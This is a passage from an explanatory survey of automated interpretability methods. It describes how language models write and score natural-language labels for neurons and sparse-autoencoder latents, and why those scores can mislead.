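| Embedding | Plain texts | How similar each text is to the label | $50 | 0.28 |

The simulation price is only possible with access to the probabilities that the simulator assigns to tokens in its prompt, which many commercial providers do not offer. Without that access, the simulator has to predict one token at a time, which raises the cost to $18,700.

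Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend on picking out the right tokens, but their scores can still differ widely. One latent labelled "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to tell marked links from other marked text. The simulator had to predict which parts of each link the latent fired on, and the label was no use for that.

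Detection and fuzzing can also disagree. A latent labelled as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing. The judge correctly accepted "is needed" when it was marked in a sentence. Without the marks, it could not identify which texts activated the latent, because such verbs are very common. The label described the right tokens but gave too little detail about their context. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason.

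They proposed two further scores, surprisal and intervention scoring. Surprisal measures how much a language model's probability for a text rises when the text follows the label instead of the phrase "Various unrelated sentences". Its correlation with simulation was only 0.15. Intervention scoring concerns a latent's effect on the model's output.

### Choosing what the explainer sees

The explainer can only describe the examples it receives, so researchers have experimented with how to select and format them. Lee and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's lists of tokens and activation values were hard to read. Their simplest alternative shows each excerpt as normal text, followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron is most active. This shortened the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. It mainly helped the weaker explainer, GPT-3.5, whose average simulation score for random neurons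 rose from 0.096 to 0.125. GPT-4's score went from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the margin of error. Adding the activation values back tended to lower GPT-3.5's scores.

The choice of examples had a larger effect on some labels. Bricken and colleagues had already shown their explainer examples from different parts of a latent's activation range, and Paulo and colleagues tested the effect of doing so. They gave 40 examples of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, taken either from the top of the range or from all of it. For one latent, the top examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television series *Buffy*. The broader label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93 and the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95. Scoring the labels only on top-activating examples would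 not have shown this difference.

Sampling from the whole range can also hide a pattern. The top examples for another latent were about food, often leftovers, and the label based on them scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. With examples from the whole range, the explainer wrote a vague description of words found near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. On average, though, sampling from the whole range gave better scores. Showing more examples helped slightly, while asking the explainer to reason step by step made no clear difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, did not write much better labels than Llama, although Paulo and colleagues had not tuned their prompts for it.

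None of these examples show where the unit does not fire. EleutherAI illustrates the problem with a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The broad label covers every activating text, so it has perfect recall but low precision. The usual simulation set-up takes most of its text from the latent's own top examples, where nearly every "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", so the broad label can score very well.

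Adding random non-activating texts does not solve this. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of text, and a random text is unlikely to contain the word "stop" at all, so a judge with the broad label would sort nearly every text correctly. Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for harder examples among texts that activate similar latents. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) searches for non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones, and reports that these are better at exposing wrong labels. It also has the explainer write a label in separate components, so that a single phrase need not cover a unit with several triggers, and revise the label through a branching series of attempts. Both changes improved the labels.

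### Training an explainer for the task

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tried to get better labels by having the explainer make many attempts. They labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They treated strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately because this model's neurons can have either. One neuron is most positive on mentions of the east coast of the United States and most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

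For each neuron and sign, the explainer writes several candidate labels, each from a slightly different selection of 10 to 20 top-activating excerpts. A simulator scores every candidate on 25 other excerpts, 20 of them top-activating and five random, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Scores can vary widely. Five candidates for one neuron included "tokens with specific capitalized letters", which scored 0.28, and a reference to "specific terms related to technical information", which scored 0.01. The winner, which scored 0.86, listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A pipeline that generated only one candidate would probably have recorded this neuron as unreadable.

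Scoring so many candidates with a large simulator would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to output activations directly, with no solved examples in its prompt. They also trained the explainer, a small commercial model called GPT-4o-mini. It wrote 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons, and they fine-tuned it to produce the best-scoring one on the first attempt. With 50 attempts, the trained explainer reached a score that the original would have needed about 150 to match. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this explainer's labels did slightly better.

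Generating more candidates kept raising the score, but by less and less. Step-by-step reasoning and additional solved examples lowered it, perhaps because they made the candidates more alike. Choosing the best of 25 candidates inflates the winner's score a little, and scores on fresh excerpts were 0.04 lower on average.

For 100 random neurons, the labels scored an average of 0.61 on fresh excerpts, compared with 0.55 for labels written by a human expert who could revise them using the simulator's scores. That simulator had been trained on the same kind of label. When the researchers switched to a general-purpose simulator, both averages fell by more than a third, to 0.38 and 0.34, though their order stayed the same. Because the choice of simulator affects the score this much, and the subject model and texts also differ, 0.61 cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's average of 0.151.

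The cost was about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. The labels mainly describe strong activations, as in OpenAI's pipeline, but Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker ones.

The choice of explainer model may also matter. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned several models to explain a subject model's internal workings. The subject model learned to explain itself better than other models did, even larger or more capable ones. Models often cannot give such explanations without training.

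### Agents that run their own experiments

An explainer that writes a label in one pass relies on the examples in its prompt, which may not show whether a unit responds to a bow tie or to the child wearing it. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) let the explainer create its own test inputs. Their system, MAIA, labels units in image-recognition models and is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

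GPT-4V writes short programs that call a set of tools, then uses the results to choose the next step. It often begins by retrieving the 15 images from a standard dataset that activate the unit most. It forms a hypothesis and tests it by generating new images or editing existing ones. For a unit that seems to respond to bow ties, it can generate a bow tie on a pet and another on a child, or replace the bow tie in a photograph with a plain shirt. The unit's activation on each image is evidence for or against the hypothesis. MAIA can also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe what a set of images has in common. This is meant to keep the agent's expectations from biasing the description.

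Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's labels with those from MILAN, the captioning method, and from human experts who could use the same tools. For each of a unit's three labels, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the unit and seven unrelated ones, giving 42 prompts per unit. Another copy of GPT-4 then selected the seven prompts that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least, and an image generator drew them. If a label is good, the images from the best-fitting prompts should activate the unit strongly, and those from the worst-fitting prompts should leave it near its baseline.

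Pooling the prompts helps catch incomplete labels. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, a dog prompt written for a rival label may be among the seven that fit the label worst and still activate the unit strongly. This works only if some rival label mentions dogs. On this test, MAIA's labels beat MILAN's in all three image models and were often about as good as the experts'.

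The researchers also built 85 artificial units out of an object detector, so that they knew the correct label for each. Some units responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. People judging which label was closer to the correct one chose MAIA's over MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and over the experts' in 53%.

MAIA did worse when it could use only dataset images or only generated ones. A better image generator improved its labels, so its tools were limiting it. The editing tool sometimes failed to remove an object or removed the wrong one, which can make an experiment misleading. MAIA also drew conclusions from very few images and looked for confirmation of its first guess. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that it still needs human supervision.

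It is also expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), running it with a newer and cheaper version of GPT-4 cost about $65 per 100 units for one image classifier and $116 for another. The first run left 10 to 20 of every 100 units without a label. Open models available at the time were poor replacements for GPT-4, often because they could not write working code. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can reuse results from one experiment in the next and runs on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

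Text inputs are easier to create because the agent can write them. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early method, SASC, that creates inputs only for scoring. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the score is the unit's average activation on those texts minus its average on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. In a test on artificial units with known descriptions, SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions.

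Agents also use such tests to improve labels. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), one agent finds SAE latents that mark a given category of text, and another proposes labels for those latents, tests the labels on real activations and refines them. Goodfire has used agents to label neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats this loop of testing and refining as part of the standard pipeline, in which labels that score low are investigated further.

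One of the best-performing current systems is DAFI, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*. It writes both input-side and output-side labels. To test an input-side label, a language model writes prompts that should activate the latent and "boundary" prompts that are close in meaning but should not. The agent then calculates

Act = share of the matching prompts that activate the latent

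Bnd = share of the boundary prompts that do not

Input score = 2 · Act · Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

Together, the two shares catch both errors in the "stop" example. If the label is "the word 'stop'", the matching prompts will include bus stops, which leave the latent inactive and lower Act. If the label is "'stop' after 'don't'", the boundary prompts may include "won't stop", which activates the latent and lowers Bnd. The formula gives a lower score when the two shares are unequal, so a label with an Act of 0.5 and a Bnd of 1 scores 0.67 instead of their average, 0.75.

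When a label fails, the agent narrows it if Act is low and adds exclusions or harder boundary prompts if Bnd is low. It tries again for up to ten rounds. Liu and colleagues compared the agent with SAGE, an earlier agent, and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model.

| System | Latents tested | Input score | Tokens used per latent |
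|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | 0.80 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 0.76 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 13.3 million |

A general-purpose agent can therefore write labels at least as good as a specialised one's, but it used over 17 times as many tokens. The token counts for DAFI and Claude Code also include their work on output-side labels. DAFI's first drafts scored 82.1%, so revision added about nine points.

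DAFI can also work without a large collection of text. It places each token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The …" and records which tokens activate the latent. Labels initially based on this evidence scored 72.7% before revision and 88.5% after. For a single latent, the search processed 87% fewer tokens than a pass over the usual text collection, and it sometimes found triggers that were missing from the collection's examples. The template works poorly for latents that need a longer context, though the agent can lengthen it when the first results are unclear.

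The agent also stores its successful repairs as written advice for later latents. After it had worked through 120 latents, the share of new ones that passed all its input and output tests rose from 58% to 92%.

The scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote both the labels and the prompts for testing them, and because the agent kept revising a label until it passed and then reported its best round. Performance also depends on the subject model. On latents from Qwen3-1.7B, another small open model, DAFI's input score was 75.3%, or 80.5% with advice it had stored while working on Gemma.

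## How a wrong label can score well

A label can be wrong about much of what its unit does and still have a high simulation score, which means that activations predicted from the label correlate with the real ones. Huang and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. They randomly picked 300 of the labels that scored at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such labels, though OpenAI had reported just over 1,000.

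### An audit of OpenAI's best labels

To measure precision, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and write a sentence containing each one. They then ran GPT-2 XL on the sentences to see whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for passages on which the neuron fired, and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether these fitted the label. They checked the generated sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. Most mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 processes whole tokens rather than the letters inside them, so the researchers used a simple program to classify text for those labels.

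On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the text on which the neurons fired. The average F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so OpenAI's labels contain information. But the simulation score did not help to pick out the better labels among the 300, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This may be partly because all 300 had simulation scores in a narrow range, between 0.8 and 1.

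A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to days only when they followed the word "on", and it also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. Another neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues tested it with pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "negligible" or "drastic" before "impact", and it responded about equally to both. They also inspected 100 labels that failed to cover some of their neuron's activations. At least six of the failures involved opposites. In most of the others, the neuron also fired on something coherent but unrelated to the label, as a polysemantic neuron would.

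The text that OpenAI used for scoring helps to explain how such labels got high scores. It consisted of ten excerpts per neuron, five top-activating and five random. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". In a test with equal numbers of both years, the label's precision is 0.5. But the simulation score can fall only if "2001" appears in the scoring text. If a share q of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

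1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If q is 0.1%, this probability is about 0.5%, so the label would nearly always get a perfect score. The calculation leaves out the top-activating excerpts, which might well mention 2001 alongside 2000. Still, random text rarely contains cases that would show the label is too broad. A tester who starts from the label can write such cases.

### Swapping activations

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model relies on. They grouped 80,000 neurons, 27% of the total, by the concept their labels mention, such as numbers, verbs or locations. For each concept they chose two tasks that GPT-2 XL performs correctly, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They then swapped in activations from another prompt and counted how often the model gave that prompt's answer, for example the capital of the other country.

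They chose neurons at random, by their labels and simulation scores, or by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test prompts. They swapped between 1% and 100% of a layer's neurons, using 256 pairs of prompts for each task. On most tasks, choosing by label had about as much effect as choosing at random. The exception was numbers, where choosing by label had more effect than choosing at random but much less than choosing by activation. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that best followed the concept produced 80% of the effect of swapping them all. So a fairly small group of neurons carried the information, but choosing by label did not find that group.

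An engineer who used these labels to choose which neurons to edit would have done about as well choosing at random. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect label for one neuron would have been of little use for editing. The result applies to one model from 2019 and one set of labels, and the labels could still be right about which inputs activate the neurons.

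Some labels are hard to test because their wording is vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Another, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on question marks. Someone reading a stored label can't ask what it means, as they could in a conversation. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. That would suit a neuron that fires on numbers beginning with 200, but a program that recognises regret or sarcasm would itself need a language model.

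### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Much of the problem lies in the choice of score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that nearly all scoring methods compare two lists, one of the unit's activation on each input and one of whether each input fits the label. The methods differ in which inputs they use, who or what judges the fit, and the formula for comparing the lists.

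The simplest example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the first three, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The over-broad label "animal" gets perfect recall, and the over-narrow labels "dog" and "cat" get perfect precision. Only IoU, the overlap measure from Network Dissection, ranks "pet" above all three. Researchers commonly show people a unit's top-activating images and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so it cannot reveal that a label is too broad.

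Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the scores. Both start with a unit and its correct label. The *missing-labels test* makes the label too narrow by marking a random half of the inputs that fit it as not fitting. The *extra-labels test* makes it too broad by marking random other inputs as fitting, until the number of fitting inputs has doubled. A good score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and in simulated units that matched their labels perfectly. The table gives some results for real units. Mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs that fit the label minus its average on the others, and balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on activating inputs and the accuracy on non-activating ones.

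| Score | Fell when the label became too narrow | Fell when the label became too broad | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
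| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

Of the 18 metrics they tried, two others passed: cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision fails because a random half of the inputs that fit the label activates the unit about as often as the whole set, so the score is as likely to rise as to fall. Mean activation difference has a similar weakness. SASC, the early method that compares a unit's activation on generated and unrelated texts, uses a score of this kind, so it could not show that "dog" is too narrow for a unit that fires equally on all pets.

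Most of the other failures occur because units fire rarely. Consider a simulated unit that is either on or off and fires on a share p of inputs, exactly those that fit its label. After the extra-labels test doubles the number of fitting inputs, the label is wrong about a share p of all inputs, and accuracy falls from 1 to 1 − p. If the unit fires on one input in 2,000, accuracy is still 0.9995. The correlation, however, becomes

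r = √[(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))]

which is about 0.71 for the same unit. Correlation depends on how many errors there are relative to the inputs that activate the unit or fit the label, and the many inputs that do neither hardly affect it. When the label loses half of its fitting inputs instead, the correlation is again about 0.71.

This protection disappears with top-and-random sampling. Suppose the sample contains 25 inputs that activate the unit and 25 random ones. The over-broad label is wrong about one input in 2,000, so the chance that any of the random inputs exposes the mistake is about 1.2%. In the other 98.8% of samples, the correlation is 1. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why labels with high simulation scores did so badly in the audit by Huang and colleagues. Correlation was a sound formula, but OpenAI's sample contained too few of the inputs that could have lowered the score.

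The same reasoning applies to EleutherAI's detection scores, since accuracy on equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts amounts to balanced accuracy.

Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. A score passes if it falls at all, and a correlation can stay high when a label misses a weaker trigger, as it did for the neuron that fired on "due" and the names of months. Cosine similarity also passes, but adding a constant to every activation changes it, even though this has no bearing on whether the label is right. The tests add and remove inputs at random, whereas a real explainer tends to confuse related categories, but the results were nearly the same when the researchers replaced the random additions with real broader categories.

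A further experiment supports the choice of correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct label is known, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. They scored every combination of unit and label with each metric, then measured how well the metric ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0. Correlation on random samples reached 0.88, F1 and IoU each reached 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation on top-and-random samples 0.66. However, random samples must be very large when a unit rarely fires. A unit that fires on one input in 2,000 needs tens of thousands of judged inputs before the sample contains more than a handful of activations.

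### Four measures in place of one

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores a label separately on four measures, called clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness, so that a low score also indicates what is wrong.

*Clarity* tests whether the label is specific enough to produce text that activates the unit. A language model writes texts from the label, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on random natural texts. If a_c is the activation on a text written from the label and a_n the activation on a natural one, the score is

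G = |2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

where P is the share of all pairs for which the inequality holds. If the unit is always more active on the written texts, G is 1, and if the two groups are indistinguishable, it is 0. The absolute value means that a unit whose activation reliably falls on matching texts also scores well.

*Responsiveness* uses the same formula, but only on natural texts. The researchers take texts from different parts of the unit's activation range, and a language model rates whether each one expresses the label's concept clearly, partly or not at all. They discard the partial matches and compare the other two groups.

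*Purity* uses the same ratings to test whether other things also activate the unit strongly. It ranks the texts from highest to lowest activation. For each text that expresses the concept, it calculates what share of the texts ranked at or above that text express the concept, and then averages these shares.

The difference between responsiveness and purity is largest when the concept is rare. Suppose that 10 texts out of 1,000 express the concept, and the unit ranks them 11th to 20th, below ten unrelated texts. Each of the 10 has a higher activation than 980 of the other 990, so responsiveness is 0.98. But the share of texts ranked so far that express the concept is only 1/11 at the first of them and 10/20 at the last, and purity is 0.33. A person looking at the unit's top ten texts would find nothing to support the label.

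*Faithfulness* concerns the unit's effect on output. The model continues random texts while the researchers multiply the unit's activation by various factors, and a language model judges how often the concept appears in the continuations. If R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the unit is off, and R the highest share under any factor, then

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

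or zero if R is below R₀. If switching the unit off gives 10% and the best factor gives 37%, faithfulness is 0.3.

Comparing the measures can show how a label is wrong. One latent fires on "under someone's belt", in the sense of having experience. Its label, "belt", was close enough to score high on responsiveness and purity, but it scored low on clarity because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing. Another unit fires strongly on the word "each" but also on many unrelated words, so its label scored low on both clarity and purity.

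Puri and colleagues applied the four measures to 1,000 random neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using labels that Choi and colleagues had generated with their trained explainer. For the tenth of labels with the highest simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness were only slightly higher than for all 1,000, and purity was lower. Choosing labels by simulation score therefore favoured some neurons that also responded strongly to things their labels did not mention. Puri and colleagues suspect that training the explainer on simulation scores made it neglect what those scores do not measure.

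They also compared neurons and SAE latents from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, writing their own labels from top-activating text.

| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Latents, SAE with about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Latents, SAE with about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The latents had higher purity than the neurons, as expected if SAEs separate concepts that neurons mix. Their clarity was lower, though, because many latents respond to something so specific that the explainer described it only approximately. The larger SAE scored lower than the smaller one on all four measures, which Puri and colleagues attribute to finer distinctions between its latents. Neuronpedia's labels for the same two SAEs showed the same pattern, with clarity falling from 0.43 to 0.29.

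The gap in faithfulness is harder to interpret. The researchers multiplied the highest observed activation for latents, but for neurons they multiplied whatever activation the neuron had on the text at hand. An activation near zero stays near zero when multiplied by a moderate factor, so the experiment may have amplified the latents much more than the neurons. The researchers also did not check whether the altered output was still grammatical, and their scoring gives no credit to neurons that suppress a concept.

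All four measures depend on a language model to write texts or judge them. Puri and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o mini, and compared its ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. Their ratings matched for 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, but for only 45% of those it rated as partly expressing it, which the method discards. The researchers had also used these measures to refine their labelling prompts, so their own labels score well partly because the prompts were tuned to the measures.

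### Trying the same unit on other text

A label can also look right because all the examples come from one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They call each number a neuron, although it is an entry in the model's final output vector, not a hidden value in an MLP block. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in each of four datasets.

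In sentences from the question site Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that began with dates and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences had characters taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Someone who had seen only one of these datasets could have written a confident label, and it would have failed on the other two.

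To find out how common this was, two people examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a neuron, a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets for neurons, 82% of the 33 for random directions and 14% of the 29 random draws. The experiment was small, but the difference between the random draws and the other two groups is large. Neurons did no better than random directions, unlike in the image classifier whose axes Bau and colleagues rotated. Across the four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

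Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ between datasets. A simple classifier can tell from the vectors which dataset most sentences came from. The second is that sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar meanings. The sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours and share a topic, even if that topic does not become more common along the direction as a whole. The third is that people see patterns that are not there. One annotator found about one pattern for every two sets, while another found more than three for every two.

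BERT's directions may still have stable meanings. The researchers divided each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of the combinations of neuron and word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of combinations it happened in all four datasets, which would almost never occur by chance. Such trends are hard to see in ten top sentences because each sentence has many properties, and the annotators may focus on a different one.

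In that case, people were reading whole sentences. An explainer that sees individual tokens with their activations has more information, but it faces the same risk if its examples and scoring text come from one dataset. The label will score well on a held-out sample from that dataset because the pattern does hold there. Scoring the label on a different kind of text is a stronger test.

### Labelling a network that has learned nothing

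Another control keeps the text and the method but removes what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on versions of it with random weights. In one version, every weight was random. In another, everything was randomised except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A third was the model before training.

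Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether the right tokens are marked. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a further control, where the trained model received a different random vector each time the same token occurred.

This seems to happen because a random network still keeps words apart. Each token enters as its own vector, and random weights transform these vectors without erasing the differences between them. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an input is a sum of a few sparse features, x = Dz. Here z lists how strong each feature is, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes only the features' directions, so an SAE may still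 be able to find them. In further experiments with toy data and word vectors, passing the data through a small random network sometimes made it easier for an SAE to describe with few latents.

In the random models, for example, one latent fired on the word "small" and received a label about adjectives of size. Another fired on "Pul" at the start of both "Pulitzer" and "Pulverizer". The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero when all of the activation falls on one token. It was generally low in the random models, where labels tended to score worse the more tokens a latent responded to. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents responded to many different tokens that a single label still described well.

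A label that scores well on a random network can still be true. "The word 'small'" may be an accurate input-side label for a latent that fires on that word, and the fuzzing score reflects this. But the score cannot establish that the model learned anything in order to produce the latent. This matters because researchers often present high average scores as evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. Heap and colleagues say that their result does not show that SAEs fail on trained models, only that the average score is not enough to show that they succeed.

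There is also evidence that scores can distinguish trained models from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found clearly better scores for a trained one-layer model than for a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smallest models than in their largest. In a study of chess models, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts may not be sparse in the input as words are. If so, a random chess model would have less structure in its input to pass on.

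*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such controls should be routine. Its title refers to a study from 2009 in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, by the standard analysis of the time, found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions shown. The paper proposes a test that applies to any method with a numerical score. One runs the method on the real network, which gives a score T, and on B randomised copies, then calculates

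p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional limit of 0.05.

The paper's experiments test probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, rather than labels. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer reliably better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. The comparison measures what the trained layers add, because much of the information is already in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers. A layer that doesn't beat the copies may therefore still contain the information.

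Randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the trained layers add anything beyond the words themselves, while comparing a model with an earlier stage of its training tests what later training added. Repeating the analysis on many copies of the model takes little compute for probes. For labels, it can mean training a new SAE on each copy and paying to label its latents, which may be one reason few labelling studies report it.

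The paper considers the objection that better methods would solve these problems without new statistical rules. It replies that many improvements so far, including random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It also exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, from such rules. Researchers can browse labels for neurons worth a closer look without a significance test, but they need one if they use the labels' average score as evidence about the model.

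### Functions with a known description

A randomised network shows what a score looks like when there is nothing learned to find. The opposite control uses functions whose structure the tester already knows, as in the *FIND* benchmark (2023). A labelling system chooses inputs, such as the names of countries, observes the outputs, and writes a description of the function. The tester can compare this description with others or use it to predict what the function will do. The benchmark also covers older systems that work from given examples.

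The study concluded that methods based only on the language models of 2023 were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretation reliably. Explainers have improved a great deal since then. A year later, MAIA roughly matched human experts on its artificial units. DAFI also scores highly, but on real latents, for which nobody knows the correct label.

Testing on known functions avoids the main weakness of the other tests, because a vague or over-broad description can be compared directly with the truth. But these functions were all built by someone who could describe them, and it may not be possible to describe what a neuron in a real model does. Failure on known functions is therefore strong evidence against a labelling method, but success is weaker evidence for it.

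## Checking labels against human judgement

Nobody knows the correct label for most units in a real model, so researchers often use people's judgement as a reference. They ask people to write labels, rate a program's labels, or mark which inputs show a concept.

### People as writers of labels

MILAN, the captioning method that served as a baseline for MAIA, was trained on labels written by people. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected these labels for about 20,000 units in seven vision models, including nearly 9,000 units from two versions of the image generator BigGAN. For each unit, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted. They were told to summarise everything in those regions in one sentence and warned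 that the regions might show several different things. Workers spent about 30 seconds on each label and earned 8 cents for it.

The three workers often described the same images differently. For one unit in a classifier, they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three may describe the images fairly, but only the second would lead a reader to expect the unit to fire on a comb. Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using word vectors from BERT and gives 1 if they are identical. The average score between workers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven models, and was 0.26 and 0.24 for the two generators. So there is no single human label to compare a program's label with.

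MILAN uses two models trained on these labels. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who sees the highlighted regions E would write the description d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any unit at all. From a list of likely descriptions, MILAN picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The second term favours descriptions that people rarely use. In an invented example, a unit fires on grass with animals nearby. "Animals" has a probability of 0.10 given the images and 0.02 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.0001. The first description is more likely given the images, but MILAN would choose the second because its total is higher (−2.81 + 1.84 = −0.97, compared with −2.30 + 0.78 = −1.52).

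The researchers tested MILAN by leaving one network out of the training data and comparing MILAN's labels for that network with the human labels. On four classifiers, MILAN's BERTScores were between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. A version of MILAN trained only on classifiers scored 0.34 on the generators' units.

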